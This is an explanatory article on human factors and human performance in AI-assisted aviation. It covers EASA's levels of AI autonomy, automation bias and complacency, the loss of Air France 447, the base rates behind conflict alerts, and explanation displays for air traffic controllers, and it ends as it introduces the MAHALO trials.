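# Human factors and human performance in AI-assisted aviation

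## What are human factors, and where does AI enter aviation work?

Human factors is the study and design of work, equipment and procedures to fit human abilities and limits. Aviation has drawn on the field for about seventy years, at first to improve the layout of cockpit dials and levers and later to help people work alongside computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering the same jobs, where it can suggest an airport for a diversion, predict that two aircraft will pass too close, or mark possible damage in a photograph of a fuselage. A person stays responsible for the outcome in nearly all these uses, so safety depends partly on how well that person can judge the AI's output, correct it and work without it when necessary.

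### What pilots, controllers and engineers decide

An airline flight normally has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. They decide whether the weather, the fuel and the state of the aircraft allow a departure, and once airborne they decide when to fly around a storm, abandon a landing or divert. They can hand over much of the flying to each other or to the autopilot, but the final say always stays with the captain, who is responsible for the safety of the flight whichever pilot or machine is steering. In an emergency, the captain may deviate from a controller's instruction.

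An air traffic controller manages traffic on a runway or in a block of airspace. The controller gives pilots clearances, which are permissions to take off, climb, follow a route or land, and uses them to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft (for example, 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically in en route airspace). Software can watch for future conflicts, a second controller can plan ahead, and in good visibility a pilot can sometimes agree to keep clear of another aircraft by eye, but the controller remains responsible for the clearances. The US tool SMART is for larger-scale planning, which happens before the traffic reaches a controller's screen.

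A licensed maintenance engineer decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly after an inspection or repair. This can mean judging whether a crack is within the manufacturer's limits or whether a defect can wait until next week. Technicians without a licence do much of the hands-on work, and instruments do much of the measuring, but in Europe an authorised engineer must take responsibility for the work by signing a certificate of release to service before the aircraft flies again.

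These jobs differ as much in how long people have to make a decision as in subject matter. A controller may have a minute or two, a diverting crew perhaps a quarter of an hour, and an engineer in a hangar often several hours. This difference matters a good deal when the decision includes checking what a computer has proposed.

### The basic concepts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, distinguishes human factors from human performance, two terms that people often confuse. ICAO uses "human factors" to mean applying what we know about people to the design of their equipment, surroundings and jobs. Procedures and training count as much as hardware. After the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, civil aviation's deadliest accident, and a United Airlines crash the following year, airlines began to train crews in leadership, communication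 and shared decision-making. This training, called crew resource management, remains one of the field's main contributions to safety.

Human performance means how people carry out their tasks in real conditions. For a long time, the aviation industry looked mostly at errors. ICAO's *Manual on Human Performance (HP) for Regulators* (2021) describes a shift towards looking at how people adapt to storms and mechanical failures and keep the system working. Human performance includes both a technician overlooking a loose fitting at the end of a night shift and a colleague finding it during a second inspection.

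Workload is how much a task demands relative to the capacity of the person doing it. When bad weather closes both the destination and the planned alternate, a crew can need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport, because they must weigh fuel, runway length, ground handling and onward connections while flying the aircraft. Too little workload also causes problems because attention drifts.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot in a holding pattern may read the fuel gauge correctly (what is happening) and realise that the reserve is shrinking (what it means), yet fail to work out that in ten minutes the alternate airport will be out of reach.

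A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic management research, describes conflict-detection aids it has developed that work from a predicted trajectory for each aircraft. Controllers who know this will expect a poor forecast when a pilot leaves the planned route to avoid a storm and nobody updates the plan. If they instead believe the tool detects every conflict, they will be reassured by an empty list of alerts.

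*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a study from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, raises the concern that an opaque AI system can weaken situation awareness because the crew may lose track of both the flight and the AI's goals. Workload may also become more uneven, with long quiet spells and a sudden peak if the AI stops working.

### Conventional automation and machine learning

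Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode compares the aircraft's height with the height the pilot selected and moves the controls to close the gap. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes such equipment as running on fixed logic with little awareness of context. The collision-avoidance system TCAS also runs on hand-written logic. It tracks nearby aircraft, estimates the time to closest approach, and issues an instruction to climb or descend when the encounter crosses its thresholds.

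Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that engineers computed in advance by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters. Neither system learns in service, and specialists can trace why either gave a particular instruction.

In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing the rules by hand. To predict how fast an airliner will climb, for example, they collect records of past flights, each with the climb rate the aircraft achieved. A learning algorithm makes a prediction for each record, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the model on flights it was not trained on. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in 2024, covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so that they do not keep changing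 in the cockpit or control room.

A pilot can learn from a manual when an autopilot will leave a given mode, but a neural network has no such rule to look up. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and however much theory pilots learn in the classroom, they cannot follow the calculation unless the designers add some form of explanation.

Errors also become harder to foresee. Developers define the conditions in which a model should work, such as ranges of weather, altitude or lighting, and gather data to match. But they can leave out a condition that turns out to matter. EASA uses "novelty" for data that meets every listed condition but should have counted as outside the limits. For instance, a damage detector might be used on a new paint finish in ordinary light, and the engineer using it would have no obvious reason to be suspicious.

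A wrong output can look just like a right one. Large language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations, are a familiar example because they can produce fluent, detailed statements that are false. Numerical models can also mislead. A forecast climb of 1,800 feet a minute looks the same on the screen whether the aircraft will climb at 1,800 or 1,200. The EUROCONTROL study interprets European law as excluding generative models from safety-critical systems for now, while EASA includes large language models in the scope of its AI work.

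Like machine learning, conventional rule-based automation can surprise its users, especially when several modes interact, and the arrival of computerised "glass" cockpits brought a series of accidents. More automation does not always mean more AI. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, simple air traffic tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, while more complex tasks are likely to require it.

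### EASA's levels, worked through one conflict

EASA sorts AI applications by the relationship between the system and its user. Its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities lists four levels, from background information processing at Level 0 to advanced automation at Level 3 (EASA, 2026). EASA's 2024 guidance splits each of Levels 1, 2 and 3 into A and B. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

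For example, suppose two airliners are at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at right angles, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. One will reach the crossing point 30 seconds before the other. At their closest they will be about 2.8 nautical miles apart (8 × 0.5 ÷ √2), well below the 5-mile minimum. A controller might descend one aircraft by 1,000 feet or turn it behind the other, early enough to maintain separation throughout.

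At Level 0, AI processes information without interacting directly with the user or contributing to a decision. For example, a model might search last month's radar recordings for places where conflicts recur. The controller on duty still finds and resolves current conflicts without help from the AI.

At Level 1A, the system helps the controller gather or analyse information. It predicts both flight paths and highlights the pair, and the controller decides what to do. Level 1B adds support for the decision. The screen shows a descent and a turn as options, and the controller accepts, changes or rejects them. A single suggestion still counts as 1B if the controller can amend it, so in practice the controller can go from deciding what to do to approving a suggestion without any change of level.

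At Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the system can carry out the remedy. It might transmit the descent clearance once the controller approves, or select and transmit a clearance while the controller can check every choice and stop every action. The controller retains full authority. At Level 2B, which EASA calls collaboration, the controller and the system share the work and can redistribute it as the traffic changes. The system might handle this crossing while the controller helps another aircraft around a storm, then return the task to the controller if the pilot cannot accept the descent. The system sends some clearances without prior approval. The controller supervises and can still intervene in every action, but has only partial authority.

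At Level 3A, the system resolves conflicts across the sector, and a person intervenes only when an alert requires it. At Level 3B, nobody supervises the operation or can override it. The aircraft may still have pilots, but there is no controller. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its guidance, covering operations in which the user is remote or absent.

The boundaries between levels are not always clear. The 2024 guidance leaves all action to the user at Level 1 in one passage but allows some automatic action at that level in another. When in doubt, developers must choose the higher level. They must also classify a system by its greatest capability, so a Level 2B assistant keeps that label even while it only displays information. The level therefore indicates to an airline or air navigation service provider what a system can do, but gives little information about what the operator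 is doing at a given moment.

EASA keeps the user accountable throughout Levels 1 and 2, even as the system gains authority. The system can already act without approval at Level 2B, but EASA expects to reconsider who is accountable only at Level 3. A controller working at Level 2B could therefore be accountable for a clearance they neither chose nor approved, which is fair only if they had a real chance to notice and stop it.

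### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete an action without that person's decision or approval. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene. In the crossing example, a controller who must press a button before the descent clearance goes out is in the loop, while one who has 20 seconds to cancel it is on the loop.

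These terms do not map exactly onto EASA's levels. Level 1 normally keeps the user in the loop, Level 2B puts the user on the loop, and Level 2A can do either. The difference can look small on a screen. For example, a prototype runway-sequencing assistant in the EUROCONTROL study proposes a new order of arrivals and departures, then applies it if the tower controller does nothing for a short time. EASA chose not to use the terms in its 2024 objectives and asks developers who do use them to define them.

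Human-factors researchers also describe people as "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what an automated system is doing. This is a mental state, so it can affect even someone with the formal right to approve the system's actions. A controller can press "accept" forty times an hour with only a faint idea of the traffic. EASA says that putting a human in the loop is not enough, because the person also needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of override and recovery.

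### Where the technology is in use

The more ambitious assistants remain experimental. In 2025 the EUROCONTROL study found no AI-based civil aviation system that shared tasks with front-line users on its own initiative and could negotiate with them. Causse and colleagues reviewed a range of prototypes for pilots and controllers, and the cockpit evaluations for which they give numbers involved between three and eight pilots. Such tests are useful for trying out a design but far too small to establish how often crews would miss a rare error. AI is easier to introduce in maintenance, because an engineer can usually check a forecast or a marked photograph before anyone relies on it.

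In the table, "in trial" means tests in real working conditions, and "in research" means laboratory or simulator work.

| Role | Use | How it works | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Autopilot and TCAS | Hand-written rules | Operational |
| Pilot | Choosing a diversion airport (COMBI) | Machine learning | In research |
| Controller | Conflict detection from predicted trajectories | Mainly conventional calculation | Operational |
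| Controller | Runway sequencing (Intelligent Sequence Assistant) | Machine learning | In research |
| Controller | Sharing en route tasks according to workload (CODA) | Decision rules using traffic and physiological data | In research |
| Maintenance engineer | Forecasting component failures | Machine learning and conventional statistics | Operational at some airlines |
| Maintenance engineer | Finding damage in images | Machine learning | In trial, with some operational use |

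## Why do people miss errors made by the automation they supervise?

Long experience with autopilots, alarms and conflict detectors suggests that operators often cannot notice errors in the output they are responsible for, even when they are skilled and trying hard. Their attention drifts when failures are rare. They check a reliable system less, depend on its advice, lose track of what it is doing and then have to take over at a difficult moment. Most of the evidence comes from conventional automation, so applying it to machine learning is partly an inference.

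### Bainbridge's ironies

Researchers still use Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) as a starting point for this problem. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

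Bainbridge, drawing on earlier laboratory studies, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over from the automation also requires practised skills, which fade with disuse, and up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn its current state. Someone who has to act at once has no time to do this, and a crew cannot shut down an airliner in flight while they work out what is wrong.

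Bainbridge also called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that judgement is as a check.

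This part of her argument applies most directly to neural networks, which have no written rules to trace, even after the event. Her claims about attention and taking over from the automation are easier to test, and later evidence supports some better than others.

### When failures are rare

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. Its half-hour limit applies to passive watching, and Bainbridge acknowledged that people who control a process by hand will notice odd readings in the variables they are using. A busy air traffic controller issuing clearances is in that position, but one who watches software issue them, as could happen at EASA's Level 2B, is much closer to a laboratory subject watching a dial.

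An alarm can alert operators to errors, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge also doubted that keeping a log would make operators pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, pilots who had to tick a box every ten minutes might do so without checking the automation.

Evidence on cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises is less clear-cut. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), some studies found that this automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. The half-hour figure is therefore better read as a warning about one kind of task than as a limit on all supervision.

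Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. It can affect people who are alert and busy. A pilot with a storm ahead, a radio call to answer and an autopilot that has held its altitude on every flight for years will watch the storm, which is usually the right choice. Even someone who checks at a sensible rate will occasionally miss a failure, so a missed failure does not prove complacency without a standard for how often the person should have checked.

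Constant checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is distinct from complacency, which concerns how often people look. It affects how they weigh what they see, so that they follow an automated cue, or fail to act without one, instead of checking other evidence. Suppose a maintenance engineer uses a machine-learning system that marks possible damage in photographs. If the system leaves a cracked panel unmarked and the engineer moves on without looking, the engineer makes an error of omission. If the system marks a harmless scratch as a crack and the engineer orders a repair without measuring it, the engineer makes an error of commission.

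Errors of omission are the greater worry in conflict detection, because an empty alert list looks the same whether there is no conflict or the software has missed one. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated "free flight", a concept in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes. They provided an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

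This result is worrying and comes from the right kind of participants, but it rests on a single conflict in a simulator. It also shows why a trial with a perfectly working aid reveals little about safety. Automation would have appeared to make controllers' work safer or less safe depending on which of the two experiments was run.

In a larger experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had used more of it were worse at detecting collisions. Sethumadhavan's explanation was that they had come to rely on the system and had stopped taking part in decisions.

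### Out of the loop, in the wrong mode and taken by surprise

An operator who drops out in this way loses situation awareness. In Bainbridge's account, an operator working by hand remembers conclusions, such as "that one will be clear of the other by the boundary" or "I need to come back to this in two minutes", rather than raw readings. These conclusions are a by-product of making decisions, so someone who has only watched has fewer of them and cannot get them by glancing at the screen.

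This effect depends on whether people use the attention that automation frees to think about the problem at hand or leave that problem to the machine. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, apparently because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because they no longer had to fly by hand at the same time.

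A narrower problem is mode confusion, in which a pilot is mistaken about which mode the automation is in. Most cockpit automation has several modes, and the same control or symbol can mean different things in each. A pilot who has missed a mode change may read every instrument correctly and still expect the wrong thing to happen next. A crew may not even know that an automatic function exists, as happened on the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash, in 2018.

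Finally, automation tends to hand control back to the pilot suddenly, often because something is already wrong. A startled pilot cannot think normally for a short time, usually about 20 seconds according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. In a cockpit, that can be much of the time available to respond.

### Air France 447

Several of these mechanisms reinforced one another in the loss of Air France flight 447, which involved only conventional automation. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in July 2012.

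The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near storm clouds. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud warning, and the automatic thrust control followed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the measured speeds disagreed, the flight controls switched from "normal law" to a version of "alternate law". In normal law, software prevents a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. This version of alternate law did not have that protection.

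The less experienced co-pilot took the controls. He countered a roll to the right and pulled the nose up, far too sharply for that altitude. The BEA attributes the size of this first reaction to startle and a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The nose rose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. A stall warning sounded briefly, and the other co-pilot asked, "What is that?"

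Within about ten seconds, both men had noticed that something was wrong with the speeds. Air France had a procedure for this, but neither called for it. The warning screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message identified the fault itself. The other co-pilot read the messages aloud in search of a cause while the aircraft kept climbing. He then noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough.

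Meanwhile, an altitude alert filled the cockpit with noise for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the return of the stall warning.

Four seconds before that warning, the flight director bars reappeared without any action by the crew. These green lines on the main display show a pilot where to point the nose, and they had vanished when the speed readings failed. They were now in a new mode, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the change. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up further. The BEA thinks he was probably trying to follow the bars. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he had reduced thrust a few seconds before.

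The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, it was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped because the measured speed had dropped below 60 knots, and at such speeds the computers rejected the angle measurement that the warning depended on. Lowering the nose could restore the measurement and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have responded to the warning by pulling up, which silenced it. The recordings end at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

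The crew were first surprised, and a 20-second startle would have taken up nearly half the time before the continuous stall warning. They then lost situation awareness, missed the flight director's change of mode and perhaps never understood what alternate law implied. If the pilot was following the flight director's bars, he made an error of commission, and a strong one, because the stall warning was sounding at the time. Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The crew could easily tell that the autopilot had disconnected, but the reason for the disconnection was not obvious.

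The BEA's study of earlier incidents makes it hard to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had never carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Those crews still kept the aircraft on a safe path, so the missed procedure does not explain the accident on its own. The BEA also points to the lack of high-altitude training in manual flying and to uncertain leadership between the two co-pilots.

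The flight is weaker evidence for complacency or failing vigilance, because the co-pilots had been discussing the weather and had changed course to avoid some of it about two minutes before the autopilot disconnected.

Legal responsibility for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash is still disputed. On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeal court overturned a lower court's decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to France's highest court and that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions.

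### Does more automation make recovery harder?

One accident cannot show how common these problems are, or whether they get worse as designers automate more. Human-factors researchers call the idea that more automation makes them worse the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, based on a 2014 meta-analysis.

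The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work or took on a later stage. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

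More automation was associated with better performance while it worked (an average tau of +0.51 across 16 studies), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine studies). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29 across 11 studies). People generally reported less workload with more automation, although two of the 12 studies of workload found a strong effect in the opposite direction.

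The pattern was strongest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. In the six studies that examined this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. However, the recovery figure comes from only two of the six studies, both run by the same research group.

If the result holds, it matters for EASA's scale because the line between analysis and choice falls within Level 1, between 1A and 1B. A developer who thinks of Level 1 as the safe end of the scale could cross that line without noticing.

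The meta-analysis calls for caution because its rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of its 18 studies tested students. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were one of only three expert groups, and their results entered the meta-analysis as a correlation of zero for both routine work and recovery.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea under more realistic conditions, with expert operators carrying out tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no effect there, but reply that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

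The trade-off looks fairly well established for people with limited experience doing simplified tasks, but it is unclear how far it applies to a controller with 15 years in the job. For an air navigation service provider worried about recovery, the sensible precaution is to keep controllers making some of the choices themselves.

### What an alert is worth

People also have to decide how far to believe an alert. Their trust is calibrated when their reliance on a system matches how reliable it is in the situation at hand. An advertised accuracy figure is a poor guide to this, because the chance that an alert is correct depends heavily on how rare the real danger is.

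Suppose one in every 1,000 pairs of aircraft is on course for a real conflict. A detector catches 95% of real conflicts and raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless pairs. Out of 100,000 pairs, 100 are real conflicts, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms (5% of 99,900). A controller therefore sees 5,090 alerts, of which 95, or just under 2%, are real, even though the detector classifies 95% of all pairs correctly.

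Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false alarms and the same 95 real alerts, so about 49% of alerts are real. If each alert takes ten seconds to check, the controller's total checking time falls from 14 hours to about half an hour.

Cutting false alarms while still catching 95% of real conflicts requires a better detector. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the existing detector's alarm threshold, but then it also misses more real conflicts. How many more it misses depends on how well it separates dangerous pairs of aircraft from harmless ones. If it gives every pair a risk score, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the original detector's two curves must be about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless pairs set off the alarm would then reduce the share of real conflicts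 it catches to 58%.

| Detector, per 100,000 pairs | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Better detector | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |
| Original with a stricter threshold | 58 | 42 | 100 | 37% |

The stricter setting would be far more pleasant to work with, but it would miss eight times as many conflicts. Reaching 49% without missing those additional conflicts requires better data or a better model.

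The absence of an alert is also informative. With the original detector, a pair of aircraft that sets off no alert has about a one in 19,000 chance of being in a real conflict, so a controller can reasonably relax a little. But when one of those rare conflicts does occur, nobody gets a warning. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on when it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and missed events tend to reduce reliance. A controller with calibrated trust might rely heavily on silence for two aircraft in level flight and much less when one of them is climbing through cloud around a storm.

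### When ignoring an alert is sensible

Controllers who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, looked at how long alerts at US facilities lasted and whether controllers responded. They estimated that 62% of conventional en route conflict alerts were a nuisance, as were 44% of those in the busier airspace around airports and 91% of en route warnings that an aircraft was too low.

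In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 real-world conflict alerts, 45% of which were false, to see whether false alerts did any harm. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Their companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports similar results for 497 alerts at five facilities, and adds that more false alerts were not associated with more losses of separation.

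So these controllers appear to have been right about which alerts to ignore. They could do so because they were already following the traffic, and the alert was a second opinion. This supports Bainbridge's remark about people who are actively controlling something, and is a serious objection to treating every ignored alarm as a human failure. The exception was conflicts that are hard to visualise, where controllers depended more on the system to warn them but were less inclined to act when it did.

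The result has limits because more than half the alerts in that study were true, compared with 2% in the worked example. (The study's 45% is the share of alerts that were false, while the example's 5% is the share of harmless pairs that triggered an alert.) Some real systems have a much higher share of false alerts than the study did. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* covers 11 months of conflict alerts from a control system in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of the 315 alerts to be false, partly because position data from different sensors didn't match. A controller there who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time, but the other two alerts might not have stood out.

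The Air France crew's experience is hard to reconcile with the controllers'. Pilots who had lost their speed readings commonly doubted warnings, and in earlier incidents this had done no great harm. Unlike the controllers, the crew had no independent picture of the situation, which would have shown them that this warning was different.

### What automation prevents

Accident reports give a lopsided view of automation because they cover the flights where an autopilot handed over control badly, but not the thousands where it held altitude through turbulence. Ground-proximity warnings and TCAS, both conventional systems, address two kinds of accident that used to kill many airline passengers: flying a sound aircraft into the ground and colliding in mid-air. Both have become much rarer. Navigation, radar and training improved over the same decades, so the decline is not due to the warnings alone,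 but few pilots would want to fly without them.

People also prevent accidents in ways that are even harder to count. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises treating variation in how people work as a problem for training, procedures or automation to remove, and argues that the usual safety measures would seldom work without that variation. A reasonable example is the crews who lost their airspeed readings in incidents before Air France 447 and kept control without following the emergency procedure.

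Even a strong lumberjack effect would not by itself justify less automation. In an invented example, controllers miss 10 of every 1,000 conflicts when working alone, 2 with a working aid, and 30 with a failing one. The aid still reduces the total number of missed conflicts unless it fails in more than about 29% of them, and no provider would buy an aid that unreliable. However, the remaining misses cluster in the situations the aid handles worst, which may be the same unusual weather or traffic in which the controller most needs help.

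## Do explanations help people judge AI advice?

Explanations change how operators respond to AI advice, but there is much less evidence that they help operators tell good advice from bad. A controller who can see why the software recommends a left turn should find it easier to notice a bad reason, and so miss fewer errors. The evidence is limited mainly because few researchers have given controllers wrong advice and counted how many caught it.

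Explainability is a system's ability to give users understandable, relevant and timely reasons for its output. Transparency is how much a display shows of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and when they say they varied "transparency", they usually varied how much of a reason the screen showed. Nearly all the trials described here come from air traffic control, and much of their software uses optimisation or hand-written rules instead of learning from data.

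### What an explanation is for

Suppose two airliners are on crossing tracks, and software proposes turning the second one 15 degrees to the right, behind the first. A short reason ("passes 7 miles behind") may help the controller accept the turn without recalculating the geometry. A fuller display might help the controller notice a mistake, such as a third aircraft that the software left out. Over several weeks, reasons can also help the controller learn to predict what the software will propose, for example by showing that it rarely turns an aircraft that is still climbing. If the two airliners pass too close anyway, an investigator will want to know what the software had calculated.

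An explanation can be meant to win acceptance, help users predict the system, support an investigation, or expose a mistake, and it may serve some of these purposes well and others badly. Acceptance helps only when the advice is right. A controller can learn to predict the system in a classroom, and an investigator has weeks to read a log, but someone looking for a mistake during a live traffic conflict may have less than a minute. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical explainability, which concerns the model and how developers make it interpretable, from operational explainability, which concerns what the user needs to know, when, and in how much detail.

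Explanations that help controllers detect mistakes are hard to design because advice can be wrong in several ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists some for conflict resolution. The software may receive incorrect data, predict a trajectory badly, solve one conflict while creating another, or lack information that the controller has. An explanation such as "Passes 7 miles behind" would not expose any of these. The controller needs to see the surrounding traffic to catch a new conflict. Catching missing information, such as a pilot's recent request to avoid a storm, requires knowing what the software took into account.

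### The main forms and the time they take

The simplest form of explanation is highlighted traffic. When the controller selects an aircraft, the display colours the other aircraft that limit where it can safely go. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) combined this with displayed plans, which are lines on the radar picture showing the software's intended route for each aircraft. A controller can take in a few coloured circles almost at once, while plans for every aircraft in a busy sector take longer to read but give more information.

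A conflict diagram takes some learning. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) describes a common version, the solution space diagram, which draws a ring around the selected aircraft. Each point in the ring represents a heading, given by its direction from the centre, and a speed, given by its distance. For each nearby aircraft, the software shades a triangle of headings and speeds that would bring the two within 5 nautical miles of each other. There is a conflict if the tip of the selected aircraft's speed line, which marks its current heading and speed, lies inside a triangle. Any unshaded point is a heading and speed that would avoid the conflict.

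Closer aircraft produce wider triangles, because the sine of half the triangle's angle equals 5 divided by the distance in miles. An aircraft 10 miles away rules out a 60-degree wedge, while one 40 miles away rules out about 14 degrees. A practised controller can therefore tell which aircraft caused a triangle, at least until several triangles overlap.

Heat maps show the alternatives that the software tried. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested one in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. An optimiser explores many possible trajectories, and the display overlays them. Green areas contain trajectories that keep the aircraft more than 7 miles apart, and red areas contain those that do not. The controller can see how long they can delay a turn before green changes to red. The researchers also tested a "storyboard", a series of pictures that goes through the solution step by step,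 then shows a less efficient alternative and the last moment the controller could act. Both take longer to read than a bare solution, and the heat map can cover other information on the radar screen.

Saliency maps, a common form of explanation for neural networks, show which inputs most influenced the output. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone 10 miles across. At each step, the network estimates how well things will go after a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The researchers calculated how much the highest estimate would change if each input changed slightly, and showed the results as bars. The bars for the no-fly zone grew as the aircraft approached it, which is reassuring. However, the bars show how sensitive the estimate is to each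 input, and this does not explain why the network preferred a left turn to a right turn. The researchers did not test the display with controllers.

Text can give an exact number, but the controller has to look away from the traffic to read it. One compromise is to show some detail first and let the controller ask for more. Venditti and colleagues did this for the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, the runway-sequencing prototype for the tower at Alicante in Spain. The assistant predicts landing times with machine learning, chooses the landing order with an optimiser, and produces explanations from hand-written rules.

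| Layer | What the controller sees | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for use after the session | 1 to 5 minutes |

These times are design targets that the researchers adapted from a model for military command systems, and nobody has yet reported measuring them. An airliner covering 8 miles a minute flies more than a mile while an en route controller reads a ten-second explanation, and 8 miles during a one-minute explanation.

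### The MAHALO trials

The most thorough aviation experiment on explanations so far comes from MAHALO, a European research project. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested advice on air traffic conflicts with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They discarded faulty data from two, leaving 18 Italians and 14 Swedes. Controllers in Italy had about 21 years of experience on average, and those in Sweden had about 16.

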